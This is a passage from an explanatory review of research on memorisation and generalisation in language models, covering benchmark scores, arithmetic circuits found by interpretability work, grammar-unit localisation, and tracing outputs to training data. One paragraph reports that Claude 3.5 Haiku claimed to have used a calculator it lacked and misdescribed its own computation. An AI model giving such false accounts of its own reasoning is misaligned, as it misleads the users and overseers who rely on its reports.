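| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Much of that drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. A model that made mistakes at random on 3% of its answers would manage this only 61% of the time. The best models scored higher than that because their mistakes were concentrated in a few questions.

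The pattern of mistakes gives little support to the idea that the models have memorised answers. An AI model that classified the wrong answers attributed 73% of them to misreading a picture. It attributed 8% to answering the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, such as giving the textbook solution to a riddle after a key condition had changed. This is the error one would expect from memorised answers or a heuristic, but it occurred in less than 1% of all attempts.

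Most failures also don't look like a model lacks a whole ability. When one of the 12 best models failed a question in a family, it usually answered the other three correctly every time. But different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that variant, compared with 11 on the other three questions together. That question may have been harder than it looked, or the models may share a weakness. Kelly and colleagues can't say whether people would also find it harder, because they tested people on only one question from each family.

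People were not perfect on those either. Each had one attempt, without a calculator, and they got 90.8% right, even though the final test kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved. Across all the candidate questions, people did best on pictures and worst on mathematics and symbols, while the models did the reverse. Under the same strict score, people might well do worse than the models on some of the text questions.

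Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the results are a better guide to where models fail than to how often they fail in ordinary use. Extra reasoning helped far more with text than with pictures. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. The remaining weakness seems to be mostly in visual perception rather than reasoning, so a model could be very good with text and still unreliable with images.

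### Proofs without familiar content

A correct final answer can come from a bad argument, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested whether models could write, check and repair whole proofs. The proofs use abstract symbols, so knowledge of the world doesn't help, and the notation is simple enough to explain in a short prompt. For example, a proof may infer "q" from "p implies q" and "p". A program checks each step but ignores small notation errors.

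The 24 models tested, all from late 2024 or later, differed much more on these tasks than on ordinary mathematics tests. GPT-4.1 scored 87.6% on MATH500 but 35% on one of the proof-writing tasks, while DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91.5% and 49%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91% and 94%. OpenAI's o4-mini had a reported score of 99.5% on the 2025 AIME competition but scored 6% on a harder proof-writing task, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 22%. Models also wrote steps that they rejected as invalid when shown those steps in isolation.

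These gaps are good evidence that a high score on a short-answer mathematics test doesn't guarantee skill at formal proof. They are weaker evidence that the mathematics scores came from memory, because writing a complete proof in a new notation is a different task and probably a harder one. The inconsistency is more informative, because a model that can recognise an invalid step but doesn't use that knowledge while writing has failed to carry an ability from one task to another. The newer models did well on several of the basic tasks, though no model solved the hardest ones. The older models' low scores are a poor guide to what the newest can do, given the machine-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

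### What a later success is worth

Once a failure becomes well known, developers can train the next model on it. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay about models from early 2025, describes a sliding puzzle with six named pieces on a board of nine squares. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves, and pieces vanished from its diagrams. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the shortest solution, but a solver found one with 15. Yet when the author began by asking Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it described a suitable method and then wrote a program that found the 15-move solution.

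The essay argues that if later models succeed on these same tasks, this will provide "zero evidence" that they are closer to general intelligence. Developers could easily teach a model each task, and the author is worried that models needed to be taught such simple things at all. Critics of this position can fairly ask, as Gilestro asks of sceptics in general, what result would count as evidence. The question is pressing because, as the essay mentions, people keep finding new simple failures even as scores on standard tests rise.

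Probability can separate the good part of the argument from the bad. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a model is general or narrow. A general model would solve the puzzle 95% of the time. A narrow model would solve it 90% of the time if its developer had trained it on the puzzle, but only 20% of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a successful model is general is

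0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51% if a narrow model would have had the training, and

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 83% if it would not.

These figures are invented, but they show why success on a task that AI systems are known for failing is very weak evidence of general competence, while success on a new puzzle of similar difficulty is strong evidence. "Zero evidence" is right only if the developer certainly trained on the task. o1-preview's success at Blocksworld is also limited evidence, because researchers had published the disguised version of the puzzle before OpenAI trained the model.

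Testers can therefore learn more by writing new questions for each generation of models than by repeating old ones. Humanity's First Exam comes close to this, because its questions were new and unpublished when Kelly and colleagues tested the models. GPT-5.6 Sol got 87.2% right on a single try and its successor GPT-6.2 Sol got 97.3%, while the strict score rose from 54.2% to 86.9%. Kelly and colleagues used neither model to look for questions that models fail, but answers from some of the tested models influenced which questions they kept. The gain can't come from developers fixing these particular failures one by one. They may have trained on similar questions, though, because the exam's categories were based on mistakes shared widely on social media.

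## Looking inside models

Two networks can get the same test score using different calculations. One might store the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, while another adds the digits and carries. Testing them on those sums could not show which is which. Altered questions help only if the two methods answer them differently, and the tester has to guess which questions those are. A researcher with access to the network itself can trace the calculation, or switch off part of it and see what fails.

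A model's own account of how it solved a problem can be false, so it can't replace looking inside the model. In a 2025 paper in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote out solutions to mathematics problems. When one solution needed the square root of 0.64, the model actually computed the square root of 64. When another needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the tracing suggests that it guessed.

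### Circuits and ablation

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has *attention heads*, which copy information from one token to another, and an *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), which processes the information at each token separately. An MLP contains thousands of *neurons*, each of which outputs a number that is large for some inputs and small for others.

A *circuit* is a small part of a network that is enough by itself to reproduce the network's behaviour on a task. *Ablation* means switching off part of a network to see which abilities suffer. Hanna and colleagues illustrate both with the phrase "The keys on the cabinet", after which a model should prefer "are" to "is". To test a proposed circuit, they run the model on this phrase but give every connection outside the circuit the activity it had for "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". If the model still prefers "are",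 the circuit contains what the task needs. They measure this as

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with everything replaced) / (score of the full model − score with everything replaced).

Suppose the full model gives plural verbs 80 points more probability than singular ones. This difference is −70 points with everything replaced and 65 points with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then (65 + 70) / (80 + 70), or 0.90.

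A cruder form of ablation sets neurons' activity to zero. Their activity is rarely zero in normal use, so later layers receive input unlike anything they received in training, and the model may fail at tasks that never depended on those neurons. Replacing a neuron's activity with its average, or with its activity on another sentence, causes less of this damage.

### Addition by voting

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the arithmetic circuit in four models with 6 to 70 billion weights. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the sum, and the MLPs from the middle of the network onwards produce the answer. The circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. About 200 neurons per layer in these MLPs, or 1.5%, are enough to produce the answer.

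Most of these neurons follow a rule that a person can describe. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. An automatic check matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. For 226 − 68, several neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they lift it above the alternatives.

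The table shows how four invented neurons of this kind would solve 36 + 59. Each adds one point to every answer that fits its rule.

| Rule | 85 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 80 and 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The answer is between 90 and 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Numbers ending in 6 and 9 give an answer ending in 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An even and an odd number give an odd answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
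| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

No single rule picks out 95, but only 95 fits all four. If the neuron for 90 to 110 failed to respond, 85 and 95 would tie. Llama's real mistakes seem to arise in a similar way. Nikankin and colleagues found that the sums it got wrong still matched plenty of neurons, but together those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score than they did for sums it got right.

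Ablation experiments support this account. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on sums that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other sums. If the rules vote on the answer, the loss should be partial, because the remaining rules still favour the right answer. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that a sum fitted reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from unrelated rules.

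So these neurons do produce the answers. Nikankin and colleagues' conclusion that they amount to a "bag of heuristics" depends more on interpretation. The researchers listed the rules by looking at the neurons, and counted a neuron as following a rule if 60% of the relevant inputs matched. Neurons that each track a range or a remainder might also be parts of one orderly method.

### An exact method in a small network

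Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs, answering all of them correctly but doing badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

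Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the network's weights. It treats numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 and 6 is at 180. They add up to 420, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network gives each possible answer c to the sum a + b a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the values from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. With k = 1, the number next to the correct answer scores 0.998, which is too close to be safe. The network therefore adds up the scores for five frequencies. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2. Removing these five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, and removing all the others slightly improved it.

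The network built this method gradually while its score on new pairs was still poor. The score jumped later, as training removed the memorised answers. For a while, the network contained a general method that an ordinary test would have missed. Nikankin and colleagues found no such shift from memorised answers to a general method in Pythia-6.9B, a language model whose makers published copies saved during training. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic already mostly used rules like those in the finished model.

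An exact method can also work by voting. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes small networks that solve modular addition by majority voting among frequencies. The trigonometric method is exact because every frequency contributes correctly for every pair of numbers, whereas Llama's neurons sometimes fail to respond to sums that fit their rules.

A network can also look disordered because of how researchers analyze it. Small networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they turn multiplication into addition by using exponents. On a clock with seven hours, 3² is 2, 3³ is 6 and 3⁵ is 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, so the answer is 5. When researchers looked for waves over the exponents instead of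 the numbers themselves, they found only a few frequencies. Describing Llama's rules differently might similarly reveal more order in them.

Models can learn the same task through different mechanisms. Earlier work found that different training settings could produce different circuits for modular addition, although *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these circuits share one abstract algorithm.

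### The same sums as rotations

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined Llama 3.1 8B and two models that Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, for example, 36 and 56 are in the same place. The line and circles form a kind of helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add 36 and 59 by rotating the helices for those numbers to produce the one for 95.

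Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by inserting artificial activity into GPT-J at the end of a sum. At some layers, a nine-component helix for the answer restored the correct output better than a 27-component general-purpose summary of the real activity. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 seem to build this helix, and later ones turn it into an answer. However, they could not find the central step of the method, which combines two helices into one. The helix also did worse than the general-purpose summary on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5. The evidence is therefore more complete for how the models represent numbers than for how they add them.

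The two accounts may largely describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 follows a wave that repeats every 10 numbers, and one that responds to a broad range resembles a single crest of a longer wave. The remaining disagreement is about whether the waves fit together into one method. The models' accuracy doesn't resolve this, because neither model carries out any method perfectly. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 right, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

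Anthropic's tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku is consistent with several parts contributing to one answer. According to a review of Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model adds using learned heuristics and features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something. These features resemble entries in a lookup table. One responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. For 36 + 59, this feature determines the last digit, and other features have to supply the rest.

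### Adding months with the machinery for numbers

Whether the mechanism is narrow depends on what else the model does with it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It also represents the months in a circle and might have answered by moving six places around it, much as Nanda and colleagues' network would, but it does not calculate with that circle. The inductive bias probe is meant to detect this kind of gap between what a model represents and what it uses to calculate.

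The main evidence comes from copying activity inside the model from one question to another. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied activity from a question about August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14 or sometimes, oddly, 114. The model had often computed the right sum even when it gave the wrong month. Asked for the month twenty months after October, for example, it computed 30 but failed to convert that into a month.

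Just 28 neurons in one layer carry out much of this computation for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. When Feucht and colleagues instead switched off every other neuron in that layer's MLP, accuracy was still 86%. The second result matters more, because the drop in the first could have come from the crude method of setting neurons to zero.

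Similarly, a small network in *Assign and Add* (2026) seems to use the same circuit to add plain numbers and to add variables whose values it has been given.

Llama's addition mechanism is therefore not tied to sums written in digits, but it is unclear how far it extends beyond addition. The same model could not do modular arithmetic when explicitly asked for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24. In the closely related Llama 3 8B, Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit for arithmetic had no special overlap with the circuit for choosing a later year, though both tasks involve comparing or combining numbers. All these results concern short sums that a model answers in one step, mostly in models that read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time, or writes out its working, needs at least some other mechanism.

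### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Mahowald and colleagues suggested that models might use language better if they separated it from other abilities, as the human brain seems to. Hanna and colleagues tested whether models already do this. They chose five formal tasks and five functional ones. The formal tasks included verb agreement, the plurals of invented words and completing "Roses are a type of". The functional tasks included naming a country's capital, keeping track of which box holds an apple, and choosing a year after 1842 for the end of a war that began then. For each task, they found the smallest circuit in each of five models, with 2 to 8 billion weights, that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

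The circuits were compared in two ways. *Overlap* is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. *Cross-task faithfulness* measures how well a circuit found on one task performs another. The table gives the median of each measure.

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
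| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The models don't appear to have a single region for the form of language. If they did, the formal circuits should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the functional ones. Two circuits picked at random, each with 2% of a model's connections, would overlap by only about 0.01, so 0.15 is well above chance but far below what a shared region would produce. Differences in circuit size lower the figures somewhat, because circuits of different sizes can't overlap completely. The circuit for verb agreement averaged 0.71% of a model's connections and the one for remembering the colours of objects 3.00%, so their overlap could not have exceeded about 0.24 at those sizes.

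The overlap between circuits is mostly a chain of MLPs that runs through the whole model and that every task used. Arithmetic in symbols and repeating a random token involve no grammar, but their circuits still overlapped with those of the formal tasks by 0.09 on average, so the functional tasks don't overlap with the formal ones only because they are in words.

Cross-task faithfulness gives more support to a division. Hanna and colleagues regard it as the more informative measure because it gives more weight to the parts that matter most. Formal circuits performed other formal tasks better than functional ones, and when the tasks were grouped by which circuits performed them best, all five formal tasks fell into one group. The division was even clearer when the circuits were built from neurons instead of connections. But the median was 0.11, so a typical formal circuit recovers only about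 a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task. These models have related mechanisms for different points of grammar, with little sign of a general one.

The functional tasks are also simple. Recalling that Paris is the capital of France takes knowledge but hardly any reasoning, so the results are weak evidence of how models solve long problems in mathematics or logic.

### Units that respond to language

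Another approach uses the test that neuroscientists use to find the human language network. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave models sentences and lists of made-up words, and picked out the units (the individual numbers that a layer passes to the next) whose activity differed most between the two. Setting these units to zero harmed the models' language more than zeroing other units did, and their activity also predicted human brain activity better than that of random units. AlKhamissi and colleagues concluded that the models have a language network of their own.

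Hanna and colleagues object that a few units in any layer can be up to 20 times as active as the rest. These units can easily show a large difference between any two sets of inputs, and even rounding their values too coarsely can ruin a model. AlKhamissi and colleagues may therefore have found units that every task depends on. Comparing those units with randomly chosen ones doesn't rule this out, because a random sample will seldom contain many such active ones.

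The method does poorly on other abilities. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied it to mathematics and to reasoning about what other people believe, in 16 models with 3 to 90 billion weights. Removing the 1% of units the method picked out did no more harm overall than removing random units. On one mathematics test, removing the *least* responsive units did the most harm. Removing the units chosen for mathematics also harmed reasoning about beliefs more than removing the units chosen for that reasoning. These results don't directly refute the result for language, but they show that a unit can respond to a task without being important for it.

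Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used a narrower contrast, between grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the same sentence. They tested seven models on 67 points of English grammar from the BLiMP test. For each point of grammar, they chose the 1% of units that responded most to the difference. Selecting units separately from each half of the examples gave largely the same set. Removing the chosen units lowered accuracy on new examples by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The loss varied widely between models, from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model.

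Hanna and colleagues' objection applies less strongly to these results. Setting the selected units to their average activity, instead of zero, also did more harm than removing random units. And when Kryvosheieva and colleagues labelled grammatical sentences as "ungrammatical" at random, the two halves shared only about 1% of their units, the level expected by chance, whereas overactive units would have appeared in both.

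Different kinds of agreement shared units. The match between "keys" and "are", between "these" and "keys", and between "girl" and "herself" had 15% to 23% of their units in common, whereas agreement shared only 6% to 8% with other points of grammar. No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 points of grammar. This looks like a mechanism for agreement in general, broader than a rule for one construction but much narrower than grammar as a whole. Some of the sharing may have another source, though, because units chosen for their response to odd word choices in grammatical sentences overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, not much less than the kinds of agreement overlapped with each other. The loss of 7.6 points also doesn't show that the models rely on the shared units, since it came from removing the units for one point of grammar and testing that same point.

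Languages share some mechanisms inside a model. In the Gemma model, Russian and English shared about 10% of their units for agreement, and Chinese and English shared about 2%. Anthropic found more sharing at the level of meaning. When its researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness activated, and Claude then answered in the language of the question. Larger models shared more of their circuitry between languages.

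### Separate parts and separate learning

Separate circuits for grammar and for capital cities don't show that a model could have learned one without the other, just as a double dissociation in adult patients doesn't show that they learned the two skills separately. A model could also learn two skills from quite different texts and use the same neurons for both. To test whether a model can learn one skill without the other, researchers can follow it through training, as Nanda and colleagues did, or train one without a certain kind of text.

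An elegant mechanism can also be narrower than an untidy one. Nanda and colleagues' network adds almost perfectly on a 113-hour clock but can do nothing else. Llama's neurons produce some errors, but they handle sums of many sizes and help with dates and times. Under the six-explanation classification, the small network has a special-purpose mechanism and Llama may have only a collection of heuristics, yet Llama's is more widely useful. Enough overlapping rules can cover nearly every case a user is likely to ask about.

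The range of tasks that depend on a mechanism indicates its generality better than its form does. Researchers could measure that range by finding a circuit on one task, disabling it with one of the gentler methods, and testing the model on hundreds of other tasks. So far they have mostly compared small sets of short, simple tasks. Hanna and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion weights because their method needed too much memory and computing power for larger ones, so their results may not hold for the much larger models that most people use.

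## Tracing answers to training data

If a model copied an answer, the text it copied should be somewhere in its training data. Researchers look for it by searching the data for passages that match the model's output, or by estimating how much the output would change if a particular document were missing. Both methods require access to the data, which companies keep secret for the largest models. Most of this work therefore uses smaller models with published training data, such as the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the release of 9 trillion tokens of pre-training text.

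### Searching for matching passages

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of a model's training data in about 4.5 seconds. The tool is fast because its index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, as a dictionary lists words. For each point in the answer, the tool finds the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the data. It keeps the runs that are long or contain unusual words and shows the documents that contain them.

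When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in its training data. The tool also found a match for part of OLMo's correct solution to a competition problem, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. This match is poor evidence that OLMo copied the solution, because many different problems need that calculation. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the output.

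The lack of a match doesn't rule out copying either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code breaks a long match into short fragments. So many documents share these fragments that the true source no longer ranks first.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched the training data of SmolLM and SmolLM2, open models with up to 1.7 billion weights, for passages similar in meaning to the models' output. They turned passages into lists of numbers that are close together when the passages mean similar things, so a paraphrase also counts as a match. Even newly written human text resembles something on the internet, so they divided each similarity by the typical similarity for human writing outside the training data. A score of 1 means the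 model's text is about as close to the training data as a person's would be. SmolLM scored about 1 when it continued passages that people had written.

Text that is unlike the training data isn't always better. One test question was what happens if you swallow gum. SmolLM2's base model said it was harmless and scored 4.88, meaning its answer was very close to the training data. The fine-tuned version warned that gum could block the digestive system and scored 0.51. Davydov and colleagues counted both answers as correct, but the test's answer is that the gum passes through, so the fine-tuned model's more original answer may have been wrong.

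### Counting phrases

A model can also rely on common phrases without copying a passage. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this in OLMo 2 13B (*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*). At each token of a solution, they took the model's 20 most likely candidates and counted how often each one follows the same preceding words in the training data. The token gets a high memorisation score if the model rates the more frequent candidates as more likely. Two further scores measure links to words in the question and to earlier parts of the answer. In one case, the model miscounted a fruit in a list and wrote "appearing 5", a common phrase in its training data.

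In school word problems, the score for the preceding words was the highest of the three for 67% of the wrong tokens. That doesn't mean common phrases caused 67% of the errors, since one of the three scores has to be highest, and by chance it would be this one about a third of the time. Across all the tasks, the token with the highest score in a faulty step was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a random token, which is better evidence of a link between memorisation and errors. Memorisation also helped on ordinary questions, where correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones. This reversed only on variants with rarer content or formats.

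An earlier study compared different kinds of task. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, used the Pythia models and the 207 billion tokens they were trained on. They paired related phrases from questions and answers and calculated

(times both phrases occur in the same document) / (times the question phrase occurs).

For example, if "Eiffel Tower" occurred 1,000 times and "Paris" accompanied it 400 times, the ratio would be 0.4. Wang and colleagues then checked whether the models gave higher probabilities to answers with higher ratios. The correlation was above 0.35 for trivia questions but was not significant for translation or school word problems. They concluded that models rely more on memorisation for facts and more on generalisation for reasoning.

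The conclusion is plausible, but the word problems are weak evidence for it. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of them, so their results don't show that they can generalise. Memory is also the right way to answer trivia questions, for people as well as models.

### Estimating the influence of a document

The most direct way to find out what a document contributed would be to remove it, train the model again and compare the two models. That is far too expensive to do for every document. An *influence function* estimates the result from the model that already exists. It combines how the document affects the weights with how much the answer depends on those weights, and allows for how firmly the rest of the data holds them in place. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, write the estimate for training sentence i as

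f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

θ stands for the model's weights, θ₋ᵢ for the weights it would have if trained without the sentence, and N for the number of training sentences. The function f measures the behaviour of interest, such as how strongly the model prefers one answer. The list gᵢ shows how much the model's error on the sentence changes when each weight changes slightly, and q shows the same for f. H describes how steeply the average error on all the data rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

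Suppose a model has only one weight, which is its guess at a number, and trains on the examples 2, 4, 4, 4 and 6. If the error is half the squared difference, the best guess is the average, 4. To estimate the effect of removing the 6, we take g = 4 − 6 = −2. Both q and H are 1, so the guess should change by −2/5, or −0.4. Retraining on the other four numbers gives 3.5, a change of −0.5, so the estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size.

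The formula is less dependable for a language model. H is too large to compute with directly, so researchers approximate it, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) did for models with up to 52 billion weights. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point of lowest error, which it rarely does. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data.

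Dai and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining small models on sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 points of grammar, they set aside all the sentences that directly showed the pattern and found the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. Models trained without these sentences did worse than models trained without a similar random set, by a median of about 12 percentage points. They did worse on every point of grammar and from all five starting models. The influential sentences shared little more vocabulary with the test than random ones did, but were much more likely to share some of its grammatical structure. This is strong evidence that influence functions can find useful sentences, and that models learn grammar partly from sentences that don't contain the pattern.

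Influence functions are less successful at tracing facts. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models with and without the sentences that link two things, such as Paris and France, and studied the facts that only the full model had learned. Of the ten sentences ranked most influential for such a fact, at most 35% mentioned both things in one collection of text, and 26% in another. With one version of the method, most of the ten mentioned only one of the two. By contrast, for sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten showed the right pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", all of the top ten sentences from a keyword search showed the pattern, compared with at most 30% from influence functions. A high influence score is a reason to examine a document, but it doesn't prove that the model learned the answer there.

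### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known use of influence functions to study reasoning. Two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, each answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions on arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations. Ranking all the pre-training data for a single question would take about as much compute as pre-training itself, so the researchers ranked a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens.

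| What Ruis and colleagues found | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Influential documents for the slope questions included a short JavaScript program that calculates the slope of the line through two points, (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁), and a multiple-choice question about that formula. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Ruis and colleagues also tried questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and mostly didn't find the pattern they had seen with the slope questions, so similar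 wording is unlikely to explain that pattern.

The missing answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the sample may have contained few of them. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample and found a complete answer to only one of the 20 arithmetic questions, though they found individual steps for 13. The same documents influenced the models' answers to different questions, which is better evidence that the models learned a method.

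After adjusting for the information in each answer, individual documents usually had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones. But the influence was not spread more evenly across documents. In the larger model, the top documents had a slightly larger share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts, though Ruis and colleagues say this could be noise. The sample may have missed rare documents that mattered more than any it contained, and the study left out fine-tuning data.

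Kou, Tian and colleagues applied influence functions to fine-tuning in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025). They estimated that mathematics examples helped with programming, and vice versa. When they used the estimates to choose harder mathematics problems and easier programming ones, a Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 20%. That is only three more problems out of 30, and the model's programming score rose by just 1.5 points, so the test gives the estimates little support.

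*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) provides better evidence that models can learn from procedures. In its experiments, models trained on abstract data from simple procedures before they trained on ordinary text. They then learned faster and did better on language, programming and informal mathematics. The abstract data contained no knowledge of the world, so the models can't have improved by copying facts from it.

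### Copying an answer, copying a procedure and combining procedures

A model that copies a procedure from its training data gains an ability that copying an answer wouldn't give it. For example, a model that has learned the slope formula from a textbook can apply it to numbers that no document contains. We would say that a pupil who did the same could calculate slopes. People who dismiss a model's success as imitation usually mean that it copied the answer, but Steven Byrnes's argument about imitation also covers procedures, because people wrote those too.

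That ability can still be narrow. Ruis and colleagues mostly found no correlation between a document's influence on one type of mathematical question and its influence on another, so a model may learn each method separately. To solve an unfamiliar problem, it often has to combine methods, such as finding a slope and then using it in an equation.

Learning separate skills doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills often solved more than 69% of problems that needed only one of them, but in almost all cases failed to generalise to problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practice on separate skills did not reliably help with combined tasks. Practice on combined tasks did reliably help, and it mostly maintained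 or improved the separate skills.

Researchers disagree about how much help a model needs to start combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems succeeded only if the model had first seen worked examples of two-problem chains. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that models that had learned each skill separately could learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. Task difficulty might explain the difference. Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on, and a model that has never seen a chain may never complete a long one.

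A model that has learned to combine steps can go beyond the combinations it practised. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 9, for example, (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) makes 56. The trained models could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with structures they had not practised. They learned expressions that split into two similar parts, such as (3 + 5) × (9 − 2), before deeply nested ones, and they remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in 9 − (2 × (8 − 5)). This is good evidence that models can reuse parts of a solution in new arrangements, although similar expressions may have occurred in pre-training. All the parts were arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't show whether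 the models could combine procedures from different subjects.

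## Patterns across deployed models

Companies that release a language model usually publish its scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Google's list for Gemini 3 included nineteen benchmarks where the model led. A model that does well on one benchmark generally does well on the others. A general ability would explain this, but so would a company working hard on each tested skill separately.

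### How closely the scores move together

*Principal component analysis* replaces many test scores with a few weighted sums of them. The table gives invented scores for four models on three tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 |

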